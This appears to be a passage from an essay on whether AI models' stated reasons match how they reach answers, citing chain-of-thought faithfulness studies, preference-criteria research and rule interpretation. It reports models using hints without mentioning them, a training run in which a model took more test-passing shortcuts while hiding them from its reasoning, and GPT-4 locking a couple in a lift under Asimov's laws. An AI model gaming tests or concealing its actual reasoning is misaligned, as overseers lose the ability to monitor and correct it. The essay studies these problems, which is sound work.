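Those models are very old, and their developers hadn't trained them to reason at length. In 2025 Anthropic tested two that were trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted it as having used the hint, after allowing for switches due to chance. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Using others amounted to cheating, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

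In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Averaged over the models, the rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and hints that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9 per cent). The second kind matters for CK because, if the reviewer had written "I'm inclined to refuse her" before asking for the model's opinion, the model might have adopted his view and given new reasons for it.

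These figures can't establish that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. Researchers usually leave it to a program to decide whether a vague remark in the reasoning counts as mentioning the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which the choice of program alone changed the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Comparing hints within a single study is therefore more trustworthy than comparing years. Young also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better or worse.

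A model that doesn't mention the hint may still have given good reasons for its answer. A student who glances at the answer key may then work out why the answer is right, and her reasoning will be sound even if she doesn't mention the key. But if the key is wrong and she still finds an argument for it, her argument must be flawed, which is a more serious problem than not mentioning the key. The models Turpin tested did this, as the fall in their accuracy shows.

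### Adding 36 and 59

A stated reason can be a good one even if it is a false account of what happened. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a clear example. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by building a more readable substitute for parts of the network and tracing which of the substitute's components influenced the answer. One route through the network estimated the size of the sum, another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5, and together they produced 95.

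When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Their technique captures only part of a network's computation, so the model may also have used steps that they did not find. The result is still strong evidence that the model's explanation did not match the way it calculated the answer.

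The carrying rule failed Boghossian's explanation condition, because accepting it did not lead the model to 95. But anyone who doubts the answer can confirm it by carrying the 1, so the rule is a conclusive supporting reason for 95, although it wasn't the operative reason. This is good enough for a user who just wants the sum, but it misleads one who wants to predict whether the model will get a much longer sum right, since the model's two routes may fail where careful carrying would not.

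### Finding out whether the reasoning mattered

The model could add two small numbers without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on which steps in a chain of thought matter, cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task well without it. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer.

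One way to tell these apart is to introduce a mistake into the reasoning, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 writes that 6 + 9 = 15. A researcher changes the 15 to 17 and lets the model continue. If it answers 97, it was relying on that step. If it still answers 95, either it wasn't relying on the step or it noticed the error, and the researcher has to read what it wrote next to find out which.

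A model's stated reasons can be incomplete even when it relied on them. A model assessing parole cases might use the prisoner's record, as its explanation states, but also favour whichever prisoner the file mentions first. *Position* (2026) describes a test that starts from the factor the model gives as decisive. If a model refuses Nadia a loan and gives her irregular income as the decisive reason, a researcher can submit the same application with a steady salary. If the model refuses again, her irregular income can't have been decisive. Engineers usually have to guess which fact to change in a test like this, but here they can take it from the model's explanation. The test can expose a false reason much more easily than a missing one, because it checks only the factors in that explanation.

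*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for false and missing reasons by changing the prompt, without planting a hint. In one example, a model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and attributed the choice to the show's popularity, which the paper classes as an unfaithful explanation. In another, a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and its reasoning did not reveal this. The paper also cites a simpler check for contradictions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, whatever caused the answers.

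Developers could also use such tests in training. *Position* recommends rewarding models when their behaviour matches the reasons they give. A model trained successfully in this way would be more like Peters's manager, whose stated reasons bind her later decisions. However, a developer might end up rewarding a model for only seeming to give its real reasons.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

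Google found an example of this danger in its own training. Developers reward models for completing tasks, but models sometimes earn the reward with a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one small training run, which was not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

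Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 per cent, as the signs of them did, the model took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. Someone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80 and thought the training was going well.

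This was a single small run, but Google did a comparable one in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. If a police force reprimanded officers for writing "I had a hunch" in their reports, they would soon stop writing it, and the force would know less about why they stopped people.

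People who oversee AI systems at work depend partly on this kind of text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### How much of a preference fits into criteria?

Even a complete and honest report of a model's reasons would leave something out if part of the judgement can't be put into words. Biederman and Shiffrar explained a surprising amount of chick sexing on one sheet of paper, but a chick has a sex whether or not anyone can describe how to see it. Whether a short story is gripping depends much more on what readers think.

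Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of such judgements criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and humour, with 317 million judgements that people had made of them in real life. The judgements ranged from votes for jokes to decisions to accept scientific papers. In each of 42 tasks, a model had to predict which texts people had preferred. The researchers compared three kinds of model:

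- **Verifiable:** a model that used only checks a computer program could carry out, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- **Articulable:** a model that could also use criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scored each text on each criterion.
- **Full:** a language model trained directly on the texts and people's judgements, with the criteria available as well.

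If the full model predicts better than the articulable one, it has presumably learned something that the criteria leave out. For example, in predicting votes for short stories on Reddit, the articulable model had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, where guessing would score 0.5. The articulable model therefore beat guessing by 0.165 and the full model by 0.292, so the criteria captured about 57 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing.

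| What people were judging | Share captured by stated criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Fiction, for "best of" lists | All of it |
| Jokes, by voting on Reddit | About 85% |
| Academic papers, for prizes | 64% |
| Academic papers, for acceptance | 61% |
| Academic papers, by citing them | 58% |
| Short stories, by voting on Reddit | About 57% |

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to state criteria for, but criteria such as misdirection worked well. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85 per cent of preferences overall, although they missed up to 28 per cent on individual coding tasks and 26 per cent on mathematical ones. Checks by a program captured much less, as little as 13 per cent on some tasks. The share of preferences that the criteria missed tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, possibly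 because thousands of voters don't have to settle on a standard, as an editor compiling a list does.

The researchers may have missed some criteria, but finding the rest would probably add little for the short stories. They had language models study examples and propose criteria in repeated rounds. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for the stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an endless search would reach only 0.668. The estimate works like counting fish in a lake by tagging them. If nearly every fish in the net already has a tag, few untagged fish remain in the lake.

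The more serious worry is that the full model may have learned something irrelevant to the quality of the writing. For example, a story might get more votes because of the hour at which its author posted it. Spangher and colleagues searched for such hidden variables and adjusted for the ones they found. On the short stories, this lowered the full model's AUC towards 0.73. If the criteria still scored 0.665, they would capture about 72 per cent of the preference, not 57. There may be other irrelevant cues that nobody has found, as there were in the X-ray networks, so part of what looks like unspoken taste may be the effect of those cues.

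Whether a criterion can be stated also depends on who has to apply it. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and they could often say what these texts had in common, such as clear writing, a new idea or a twist at the end. But they found it hard to explain these qualities further, and a language model told to look for "novelty" may not recognise it. Biederman and Shiffrar's instructions worked because every student could already see whether a bead was round. Spangher and colleagues sensibly don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

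Their results suggest that insisting on stated criteria makes predictions less accurate. When the full and articulable models disagreed about which paper researchers would cite more, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the articulable one. For accepted answers to mathematical questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often. But a model that predicts people's preferences well also predicts their prejudices. If a bank trained one on its loan officers' past decisions, the part of their judgement that no criterion captured might be insight into character or dislike of certain accents. A literary magazine could reasonably take that risk when choosing short stories, but Nadia's bank would need a better reason to take it when assessing her.

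### Different readings of the same rule

Stating a criterion doesn't settle how anyone will apply it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator who had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during an outbreak of a deadly virus, the model locked them in the lift. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The model could cite the first law for both decisions.

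He and colleagues then studied such disagreements systematically. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85 per cent. One of the two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This is difficult to apply to a reply such as a pancake recipe, which a generous reader will pass because pancakes benefit people and a strict one will fail because it indicates no such desire.

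Lawyers have methods for reading unclear statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or asking what the rule is for. When the researchers told all five models to use the same method, the models generally disagreed less, though the effect varied with the rule and the method.

Rewriting the rules worked better. In this test, one model read each rule in 12 different ways. The disagreement score ran from 0, when all 12 readings gave the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. If one reading differed from the other 11, the score was about 0.41.

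| Original rule for replies | Score | Revised rule | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the second revision looks like one. A pancake recipe neither condones nor opposes torture, so it satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. The readings now agree because the new wording settles how to treat such cases. That may well be an improvement, just as a limit of 55 was clearer than "reasonable and proper", but somebody has to decide whether it is the rule they wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

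More detailed rules don't always produce agreement among people. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. This fits Brown's view that people should submit their judgements to others with the relevant expertise. It also means a model can accurately name the rule it followed but leave out the interpretation that decided the case.

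### Proofs that carry their own grounds

Some answers come with reasons that anyone can check without knowing how the answer was produced. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, a user can check this by multiplying the two numbers.

Nobody can state how the systems found these proofs. But both companies supplied versions in Lean, in which a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by stated rules. The system may have reached its conclusion through these steps, or reached it some other way and found the steps afterwards. A mathematician who wants to know whether VP ≠ VNP doesn't need to know which, because the steps support the result either way. She still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she means by "VP ≠ VNP", and to trust the checking program.

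If every step of a proof is correct, no further fact can make its conclusion false. Parole decisions lack this guarantee. A prisoner's two earlier prison terms are a real reason to refuse him parole, but other facts can outweigh them, so the stated reason can be true and the ruling still wrong. It therefore matters which reasons actually determined the ruling, and a language model's fluent account of its reasoning can't establish that.

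Some everyday decisions are much closer to a proof. A program might search through millions of school timetables in a way that no one could follow, but anyone can check that the timetable it chose never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. If a language model tells a customer that her phone bill is €10 too high because the same charge is listed twice, she can look at the bill and add it up. A clerk who refuses a driving licence to a 15-year-old where the minimum age is 17 needs only the rule and a birth certificate. Unlike a theorem, these decisions depend on facts that somebody may have recorded wrongly, but a person can check those facts without knowing how the clerk or the program reached the decision.

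An X-ray diagnosis differs from a proof because the word "pneumonia" on a screen contains no grounds for believing it. Doctors have to get that evidence elsewhere, by running further tests or measuring how often the system is right. Grading an essay, choosing the best short story and deciding whether 85 is too fast for a hilly road are even less like a proof, because any later check is largely another person's judgement.

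Many decisions require both calculation and judgement. A timetable without clashes can still be unfair to the teacher who works every Friday afternoon, and no calculation shows how much her Fridays matter. In mathematics, Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that anyone will find it illuminating. Spangher and colleagues found that on a mathematics question-and-answer website, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answers the askers would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Written criteria such as brevity and clarity did better, at about 0.65.

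Operative reasons also matter even when there is a conclusive reason in each case. At night, a radar reading of 65 on an ordinary Montana road proved that the driver was speeding, regardless of why the officer had noticed the car. If he stopped only red cars, every ticket he wrote could be correct, but the drivers would still have a fair complaint about how he chose them.
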